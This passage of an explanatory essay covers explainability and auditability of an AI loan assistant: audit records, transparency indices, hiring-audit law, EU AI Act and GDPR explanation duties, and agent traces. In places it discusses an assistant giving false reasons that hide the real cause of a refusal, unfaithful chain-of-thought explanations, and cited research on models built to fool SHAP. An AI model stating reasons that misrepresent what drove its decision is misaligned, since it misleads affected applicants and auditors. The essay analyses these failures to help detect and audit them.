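The decision to cite depended on many components, including an early step that linked the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. Changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The model therefore seems to cite a document largely because the document and the question mention the same thing. If the bank's assistant works the same way, it might cite any paragraph about personal loans,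 whether or not it had taken the ceiling from there.

van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model decides whether to cite through a process that runs in parallel to answering. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the separation is an inference. To read "Kampala" in the document, the model must also find the sentence about Uganda, and the same matching step could serve both purposes. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

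Their interventions give some further evidence that citing can vary independently of answering. Multiplying the output of citation-favouring components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. When they applied a similar adjustment to the whole set of questions, the model cited relevant documents more often, but also cited irrelevant ones slightly more often. A developer could therefore raise the number of citations without making the answers depend more on the sources.

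## Auditability through documents, records and outside checks

The loan officer can open paragraph 12 to see whether the bank's policy supports the refusal. A regulator who arrives eight months later needs other facts: whether that paragraph was in force on the day of the refusal, which version of the assistant was running, what data its developers had trained it on, what the application form contained, who had approved the assistant, and whether the bank had followed its own procedure. The regulator's ability to establish these facts without simply trusting the bank depends on what records the bank keeps and who it lets inspect them. The bank can therefore make the assistant more or less auditable without changing the model.

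### Documents, logs and audits

Documentation describes a model, dataset or product in general. A model card explains how developers built a model, what they intend it for and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it. A system card covers a whole product, such as a language model together with its filters and tools, and usually reports safety tests.

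*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends model cards and datasheets as evidence for auditors. Its own example, a smile detector trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, shows why auditors should also look at the data. The paper lists the collection as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but those figures are almost certainly reversed. Someone who read only the document would conclude that the detector needed more lighter-skinned faces, while someone who looked at a few hundred of the photographs would notice the error.

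Traceability, the ability to link a particular output to the version and inputs that produced it, depends on logs. A model card may give the assistant's error rate, but it can't show which version processed this applicant's form on 3 March.

An audit is an independent judgement against a stated criterion. With the same records, the bank might pass an audit of whether it logs every case but fail one of whether postcodes affect its refusals. Laws tend to state the criterion loosely, so auditors often have to develop it themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) turns New York City's short legal definition of a bias audit, "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", into criteria on unequal outcomes, governance and risk assessment.

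### The records behind one refusal

Suppose the regulator picks out the applicant with the 46% debt ratio, and the bank has kept everything it could reasonably keep.

| Record | What the regulator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Case log with the form, retrieved passages, instructions and full output | The assistant received the postcode and paragraph 12, and recommended refusal | Whether the postcode changed the recommendation |
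| Register of model, instruction and search-index versions | Which versions handled the case | What the model's developer trained it on, if the bank rents the model |
| Old editions of the policy manual | The ceiling was 43% that day | Whether 43% is a reasonable ceiling |
| Approval file with test results and a signature | Who approved this version, and on what evidence | Whether the test cases resembled real applications |
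| Officer's entry | An officer confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds | Whether the officer would have noticed a mistake |
| Validator's report and the bank's reply | The bank knew of the suspicion about postcodes in January and ordered a retest | Whether the retest could have detected the problem |

The log includes the assistant's chain of thought, but written reasoning may omit what influenced the answer. To find out whether the postcode mattered, someone has to run the same version again with a different postcode. That may be impossible if the bank rents the model and the developer has since withdrawn that version. One rerun is not enough, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. If the original form led to refusal in 19 of 20 reruns and the altered form in 6 of 20, the postcode clearly affects applications like this one, but nobody could establish what a different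 postcode would have changed in the single run on 3 March.

The officers' entries are ambiguous too. If officers overrule 1% of recommendations, the assistant may nearly always be right, or the officers may barely be checking them. The regulator could ask the bank to slip files with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the officers catch.

The regulator also needs a reason to believe the log. The bank can help by using hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if anyone alters a single character. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and every evening the bank sends the latest hash to an outside body. If the bank later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. But the bank could still have left a case out from the start, or logged a false postcode. The regulator could look for missing cases by comparing the log with another record. For example,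 if the bank posted 9,140 refusal letters but logged only 9,112 refusals, 28 are missing from the log.

*Pramana* (2026) proposes recording each claim an AI system makes, together with its source, when the system makes it. The paper argues that without such records, auditors of an opaque hiring tool must reconstruct each candidate's score from logs, but this is true only if the logs don't contain the score. The stronger argument for such records is that they help people contest decisions. An entry such as "car loan outstanding, according to the credit file of 2 March" gives a refused applicant something specific to dispute, although it doesn't show that the car loan influenced the refusal.

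### What an auditor can test with different access

With query access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors usually get no more than this, because companies treat training data and unreleased models as trade secrets. Query access was still enough for one outside audit they cite, which found that commercial face-analysis systems had large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

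At the bank, the auditor could pick 300 real applications at random, change only the postcode and compare the recommendations. If none changed, the auditor could be 95% confident that postcodes alter fewer than about 1% of recommendations, because if they altered 1%, 300 tests would show no changes only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a bank with 100,000 applications a year, postcodes could still alter nearly 1,000 recommendations. The auditor also has to trust that the bank has connected the test account to the version its customers get.

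An auditor with access to the internals can check the model's version by computing a hash of its parameters and comparing it with the version register. The auditor can also keep a copy of the model for later reruns. To test whether the model uses postcodes, the auditor can search its activations for a postcode feature, remove that feature and see whether recommendations change. However, the experiments on circuits showed that disabling one route to a refusal doesn't rule out others. The auditor also can't tell from the parameters who approved the model.

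The auditor needs the company's documents and staff for that. An email might show that a manager approved the assistant before testing finished, and training records might show that developers removed postcodes from the data in the third version. But even if every signature is in place, the model may still infer the district from the name of the applicant's employer.

Each kind of access makes the others more useful. Suppose postcodes matter only for rural applicants with irregular income, who submit 2% of applications. A random sample of 300 applications would include about six of theirs. An auditor who had read the validator's report would know to draw all 300 from that group.

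### An audit framework for use inside a company

Outside audits usually come after a system has harmed people, so Raji and colleagues designed a framework for a company's own employees to use before launch. It has five stages, each with its own documents.

1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles the company has committed to. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the system's social impact.
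2. In mapping, they list who built which part, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This method from safety engineering lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the loan assistant, the list might include counting a debt that the applicant has paid off.
3. In artifact collection, they gather model cards, datasheets and design documents against a checklist. If a document is missing, they can make the product team write it or write it themselves.
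4. In testing, they try inputs that are likely to cause the listed failures, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the principles and agree a plan for fixing problems. They put everything into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices, and summarise it in a report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented projects. A photo booth that takes a picture when people smile could go ahead after its developers retrained it on more varied faces and asked users for permission. A tool that screens reports of child abuse might have to be abandoned, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

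The framework doesn't define what counts as passing an audit. Raji and colleagues accept that engineers will want to know how close a classifier's performance across groups has to be, and they hope the field will develop such thresholds. Until it does, two teams could complete all five stages and reach opposite decisions about the same product. Writing missing documents afterwards is also a weak remedy, because a datasheet written in June can inform later users but is poor evidence of what the team considered in January.

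Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. They present internal audits as a supplement to outside ones, partly because the audit documents can later go to third parties. The regulator benefits only if the bank hands those documents over.

### How much developers disclose

If the bank rents its language model, it can pass on only what the developer has disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 developers a score out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their main models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

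The fall from 58 to about 41 overstates how much developers changed. Four companies entered the index in 2025, and all four scored in the bottom half. The other nine averaged about 49, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report, so the change in the list of companies may account for roughly half of the fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cautions that the researchers also revised their criteria that year. Still, some developers became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in its 2024 report but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

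A company's score also reflects how much work it put into answering. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team compiled reports for the other six. The seven that submitted their own reports scored considerably higher. The index covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

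Developers often publish test results, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to recreate it, and only IBM gave auditors and other outsiders access to that data.

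Some developers release their models' internals but withhold the documents. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the parameters of their main models, but averaged only 30 on the index. An auditor could search those models for a postcode feature and still not learn what data they were trained on. Many other developers withhold the internals as well. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that in 2025 developers most often released models through an interface that limits what users can do with them, and rarely shared their training code.

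### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and, as *Pramana* notes, tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and increase for later ones, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

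Employers published only 19 such audits in the law's first six months, according to a study by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from that number, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to report the decision. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may have no tool that the law covers.

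The main figure in a published audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. If recruiters then interview 20 of the recommended men and 9 of the recommended women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.09 / 0.20 = 0.45. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision, so an auditor could report either number. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

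For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, no woman gets an interview.

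Filippi and colleagues worked for an auditing company, as did Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to help employers comply. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports problems with the metrics, the reliability of the underlying data, and which demographic groups the tests include. Auditing companies may gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check the arithmetic of the median test.

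Local Law 144 imposes no legal consequence for a poor audit result. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.45 has done what the law requires, although candidates could use the figure in a claim under other discrimination laws.

### Current duties to document and audit

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the records in the loan case because it classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to prepare technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers, such as the bank, enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. These articles do not cover an individual applicant's right to reasons.

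Providers of high-risk systems were originally due to meet these requirements from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, authorities will be able to request the technical documentation, but it will not be public, and providers of credit-scoring systems will assess their own compliance. Providers will therefore produce many of the records an auditor needs, but the Act will not require an independent audit.

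A duty to disclose also achieves little if companies ignore it. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They assessed five summaries from other developers, including Hugging Face and the Swiss project Apertus, and four met the standard. Small teams had managed it, so the largest companies should be able to as well.

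In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. As in New York, how much those audits reveal will depend on the criterion and on what the auditors are free to examine. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

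### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and choosing each step based on earlier results. Suppose the bank lets its assistant gather evidence and close cases. The log for one applicant shows that the agent fetched the credit file at 10:02, calculated a ratio of 46% at 10:03, looked up average house prices in the applicant's postcode at 10:04, and sent a refusal at 10:05. The regulator can see from the log what the agent did, but not why it looked up house prices or whether they affected the refusal.

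Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that feature attributions suit single predictions, but that agents should be diagnosed from their traces, the step-by-step records of actions and results. They first made slight changes to the input of a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and other jobs. The ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for a logistic regression (a correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). This test measures stability, and unfaithful explanations can also be stable.

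An agent handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 then read each of the agent's traces without being told the outcome and flagged violations of six rules.

| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Strayed from the user's request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departed from its plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
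| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the state, for instance by treating a cancelled booking as active, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs flagged for this problem and 73.5% of the other runs. Chaduvula and colleagues write that the problem reduces the chance of success, but difficult tasks could cause both the confusion and the failure. The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to flags in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The pattern did not recur in a second set of 33 web tasks, but the agent used there succeeded only twice, so this is weak evidence against the pattern.

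The comparison with attributions is weaker still. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that regression. SHAP ranked straying from the request and losing track of the state as the most important flags across all runs. It couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong, because the researchers had removed the order of the steps before applying it. The attributions also described the regression, not the agent. A fairer test would apply an attribution method to the agent's choice at each step. It would also have people mark where each run failed, because without those labels nobody knows how often GPT-5's diagnoses were right.

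Their proposal for what to keep is more useful than the comparison. They recommend storing each explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of reliability checks, such as replaying the run. The regulator could have the bank restart the loan agent many times from its state at 10:04, including the house prices in only half of the replays. If the agent refused the loan in 45 of 50 replays with the prices and 20 of 50 without them, the prices affected its decision. For this, the bank would have to save the complete state of the task at every step and use dummy tools so that the replays didn't send letters to the applicant.

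### Generating explanations and governing them

*TRACE* (Pathak, October 2026) argues that generating explanations and governing them are different problems. SHAP can explain a single prediction, but a regulator may ask what share of a bank's decisions have adequate explanations, whether that share is falling, and whether the gaps are in the decisions that matter most. Pathak concludes that installing SHAP does not solve a company's governance problem.

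A bank can discover that LIME works well for one group of applicants and badly for another only by checking explanations across many applications, and someone then has to act on the result. This idea predates Pathak's paper. Raji and colleagues had already quoted Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas on the need to explain the process behind a model as well as the model itself.

Pathak goes further and offers a score for "explainability debt", the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation reaches a quality of 0.75. Quality is a weighted sum:

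quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP features account for. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features. Stability is how little the explanations for similar decisions change from week to week. In a case study of a fraud-detection system, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in a year while the system's accuracy stayed at 98.46%. Pathak reports that the trend predicted the audit failure six months ahead.

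The figures don't support that prediction. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 in 51 weeks is about 0.002 a week, but Pathak reports a slope of 0.008, which would have taken the score above 0.5. On the day of the audit, the score was still below 0.25, the limit it had supposedly crossed. Pathak dates the enforcement of Article 13 to August 2026, before the postponed deadlines. Pathak also reads the article as a duty to explain individual decisions on demand, but it concerns information for deployers. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

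The case study also weakens the case for strictly separating the two problems. By Pathak's account, the auditors asked why the system had blocked one particular transaction. They wanted an explanation of a single decision, and better monitoring would have helped only by prompting someone to produce a better explanation. The debt score consists of SHAP and LIME results, and none of its three parts tests faithfulness. Pathak cites research showing that developers can build models that fool SHAP into giving harmless explanations of biased predictions. A bank could therefore report a falling debt score while its notices still gave the debt ratio as the reason for refusals that the postcode had caused.

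## What the law asks for when it requires an explanation

A regulator can demand audits and records, but a refused applicant has to rely on duties that the bank owes to individuals. Three such duties could apply to the loan case, depending on where the bank operates.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, to an applicant it refuses | A specific statement of the "principal reason(s)" |
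| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the use of personal data, to the person the data describe | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk AI system, to a person affected by a decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

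### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the refusal followed its internal standards or policies. A notice that said only "refused under paragraph 12 of our lending policy" would therefore breach the rule, even if paragraph 12 supported the refusal.

Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of a car counted against a loan, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A lender that ticks the nearest item on a sample form breaches the rule if it used a different factor. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant,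 so the rule requires strict faithfulness but little intelligibility. For example, "Debt-to-income threshold exceeded" is probably specific enough, although the applicant may not know which debts the lender counted.

The same notice is unlawful if the postcode was a principal reason and the bank left it out, even though 46% is above the ceiling. The bank would also struggle to defend itself by saying that the loan officer looked only at the ratio, because the rule covers factors the lender scored as well as those it considered. Naming the postcode would correct the notice, but it could expose the bank to a discrimination claim if postcodes stand in for race. American courts treat deterring discrimination as one purpose of the notice, because lenders know they must explain their decisions. Regulation B does not prescribe one way to rank contributing factors, so the accuracy of a bank's notices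 can depend on its method of selecting reasons, such as the procedure Shanklin and colleagues examined.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded that lenders may not use a model that is too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In a footnote, it added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. On that view, the bank could not copy a SHAP ranking or the assistant's chain of thought into a notice without testing it.

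The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's position is that guidance is unlawful if it goes beyond the statute or regulation, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the duty to name the factors actually scored never depended on the circular. But a bank now has more room to argue that a reasonable approximation is accurate enough, and a court would have to decide that from the regulation itself.

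### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The person also has a right to information under Article 15(1)(h).

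In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency claimed trade secrecy, lost in court in 2019, and still told her nothing more. It had told her only that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it had disclosed showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

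A Vienna court appointed an expert to help decide what information the agency still had to give CK. The expert said the agency should provide at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

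The Court of Justice did not adopt this list but held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it has to let her understand which of her data the agency used. Giving her only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the score behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had shown her, it also has to explain the difference.

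The Court derived this from the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express a view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. Under the holding, the explanation must be faithful to what the organisation actually did and intelligible to the person receiving it. Even a complete and accurate technical file would therefore not satisfy the applicant's right unless the bank added a short explanation.

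The Court also suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement can be true and still mislead. In the SHAP example, the applicant scored 0.90 on the small scoring model, and any score above 0.75 led to refusal. The bank could truthfully write that a lower debt ratio and a better employment record would together have lowered the score to 0.60 and led to approval, without mentioning that a different postcode alone would have lowered it to 0.72, which is also low enough. This notice probably breaches Article 15, because the applicant cannot tell from it that the bank used the postcode. A notice that names only the debt ratio has the same defect.

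### Trade secrets and human reviewers

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if giving access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person receives.

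The Vienna court had also asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to check the explanation herself. She can check her own data under the general right of access, but the judgment gives her no automatic right to the other scores the expert wanted her to have. The bank's applicant similarly has a right to a faithful explanation, but if the bank claimed secrecy, the applicant would depend on an authority or court to compare the explanation with the model.

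It is less certain that the GDPR duty covers the bank, because a loan officer reviews each recommendation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. In that case one company produced the score and another used it, whereas the bank runs its own assistant. Still, an officer who confirms a refusal after 40 seconds looks much like a lender that draws strongly on a score. If the officers genuinely reassessed every file, the bank could argue that its decisions were not solely automated, and the applicant might then lose the right to an explanation under the GDPR.

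### Whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation

Scholars had argued about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation since before it took effect in 2018. Goodman and Flaxman said it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it did not, because the phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, and recitals are not legally binding. Legislators had removed the right from the binding articles. Selbst and Powles wanted the debate to focus less on the label "right to explanation" and more on what the regulation's express requirements mean in light of their purpose.

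The Court's reasoning is closest to Selbst and Powles's approach. It started from the binding words "meaningful information", interpreted them by their purpose, used Recital 71 as support, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result in the person's own case, so a general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough. Eight months later, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still called the right implicit, which fairly describes the wording of the articles but no longer describes the law as the Court interprets it.

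The judgment did not settle how useful the right is. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt its effectiveness, partly because the GDPR's rules apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. The Court also left national courts to decide how much detail is enough. The kind of explanation that suits a score with ten inputs may be hard to produce for a language model that processes a whole application.

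### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Credit scoring is on that list. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide from Agent Liability EU, adds that the decision must have an adverse impact on the person and that systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. A credit applicant whose refusal was effectively automatic would therefore turn to the GDPR, while one whose file an officer really reassessed might need Article 86. The EU's Consumer Credit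 Directive also contains a duty to explain, which may partly overlap with these provisions.

The deployer must explain the AI system's part in the decision and the decision's "main elements". In the loan case, the bank would have to disclose that an assistant recommended refusal and an officer confirmed it, and explain why. It would breach the duty by refusing to answer, hiding the assistant's part or giving the applicant a technical file they could not follow. Whether the bank would have to disclose the role of the postcode is less clear. If the officer read only the debt ratio, the bank might argue that the postcode was an element of the recommendation but not of the decision. That argument would be weak if officers usually approved the same files when they did not see the recommendation.

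Lawyers can also disagree about whether Article 86 applies yet. For credit scoring, the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The rest of the Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk and nobody owes an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to Annex III, which names credit scoring. The applicant's reading fits the wording at least as well, but a cautious applicant would not rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

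Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the postponed requirements will apply to systems marketed before that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If the exemption extends to Article 86, a bank that bought its assistant in 2026 and never changed the design might not owe this explanation even in 2028.

### Explanations as a means to contest a decision

A common objection to all three duties is that the person with the least information and time has to request or read the explanation, notice what is wrong with it and pursue a complaint. Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by algorithms mostly want something done about it, and that outside audits may achieve more. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people in one district, 50 of them complain and 30 win. The other 970 still have no loan, and the assistant may go on refusing their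 neighbours. No single notice shows that the district's refusal rate is unusually high.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that explainable AI concentrates on the algorithm and neglects the social setting of the decision, and that the law should require justification rather than explanation. A notice that truthfully gives the postcode as a reason would be faithful and easy to understand, but it would not establish that a bank may refuse people credit because of where they live.

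The main reply is that an explanation makes a decision contestable. Nobody can challenge the bank's use of postcodes, or demand a justification for it, without knowing about it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls contestability the "backbone" of Article 22, a term it takes from Bayamlıoğlu, and treats explanation as a means to it. An explanation can include any evidence that helps a person understand how the organisation decided, so the applicant might ask for the refusal rates in neighbouring districts as well as a list of influential features. It is uncertain whether a court would order the bank to provide those rates, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment concerned the use of CK's own data.

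The reply is convincing for mistakes about one person. If the bank counted a car loan that ended in March, the applicant is the one most likely to notice, and an audit of average error rates could easily miss the error. The reply is weaker for a fault that affects a whole district, where a successful complaint may change one decision but not the model. Even then, one accurate notice that names the postcode could give a supervisory authority a reason to examine the bank's other refusals.

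## Whether a system can meet one sense and fail another

Suppliers often offer several kinds of explanation together. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, list chain of thought, retrieval-augmented generation and feature attribution as forms of local explanation. A supplier could call an assistant explainable because its citations are accurate, and the bank might then assume that the assistant's stated reasons are true. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how the senses of explainability are related.

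### The separability argument

The case for keeping the senses apart has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The senses relate different things. Interpretability relates a person to a model, intelligibility an explanation to its reader, faithfulness an explanation to the computation behind an output, grounding a claim to a source, and auditability outsiders to a system and its operator.
2. For any two senses, a system can meet one and fail the other.
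3. Evidence that a system meets one sense is therefore not evidence that it meets another.

The first premise follows from the definitions, but it doesn't establish the second, which needs examples to support it. Two relations can be different even when one implies the other. For instance, being someone's mother is different from being older than them, but every mother is older than her child.

Each cell below describes a variant of the bank's system that meets the sense on the left and fails the sense at the top. The scorecard is the short one that a loan officer can add up by hand.

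| Meets | Fails interpretability | Fails intelligibility | Fails faithfulness | Fails grounding | Fails auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | – | Scorecard; notice says only "55 points" | Scorecard; letters give random reasons | Scorecard; its 43% cap is in no policy | Scorecard; outsiders may not see it |
| **Intelligibility** | Opaque model; notice says which debt to cut | – | Another program's comments help officers catch errors | Clear advice, no source | Helpful notices, no logs |
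| **Faithfulness** | Opaque model; tests confirm the stated reason | 200 accurate word scores | – | True reason, no rule cited | True reason, deleted the same day |
| **Grounding** | Opaque model; right paragraph cited | Right paragraph, in legal jargon | Right paragraph cited after a postcode refusal | – | Right paragraph, no other records |
| **Auditability** | Opaque model; full logs and test access | Full logs; notice says only "refused" | False reasons, but outsiders can rerun cases | Invented citations, all logged | – |

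Two of these cells may look doubtful. The other program's comments come from a second program that applies the bank's lending policy to each file, with no information about how the assistant reached its recommendation. They could help an officer notice a wrong recommendation, but they don't describe the assistant. In the case of the false reasons, the assistant cites the debt ratio for refusals that the postcode caused. But the bank keeps every input and lets a regulator rerun cases with other postcodes, so outsiders can discover the actual cause.

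### Why the conclusion is too strong

The table supports the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A single counterexample shows that a system can meet one sense without meeting another, but meeting one can still be evidence of meeting the other.

Suppose 100 banks use different assistants, and 50 of the assistants give faithful reasons. Loan officers are convinced by the reasons from 40 of the faithful assistants and 20 of the unfaithful ones. A bank that knows only that its officers are convinced can raise its estimate of the probability that the reasons are faithful from 50% to 67%, because 40 of the 60 convincing assistants are faithful. Plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness in this case. If the developers later train every assistant to sound convincing, all 100 will convince the officers, and the estimate will return to 50%.

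*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a link of this kind and a way to break it. The researchers had language models explain their own predictions by editing the input so that the prediction would change. They counted an explanation as faithful if the edit did change the prediction. For example, the bank's assistant might say it would approve the loan if monthly debts were $1,700. If it still refuses after that change, the explanation is unfaithful.

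Larger models gave more faithful explanations, and their edits targeted more of the evidence that people considered relevant. Across model sizes, then, more human-like explanations tended to be more faithful. But when the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits became smaller and more human-like but less faithful. Anyone who relied on the pattern across model sizes to judge the faithfulness of these explanations would have been misled.

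Meeting one sense of explainability doesn't guarantee meeting another. A bank that uses evidence of one as a substitute for evidence of the other needs to show that the two are linked in its own system, and to check again after any change to the model or the prompt.

### Where one sense depends on another

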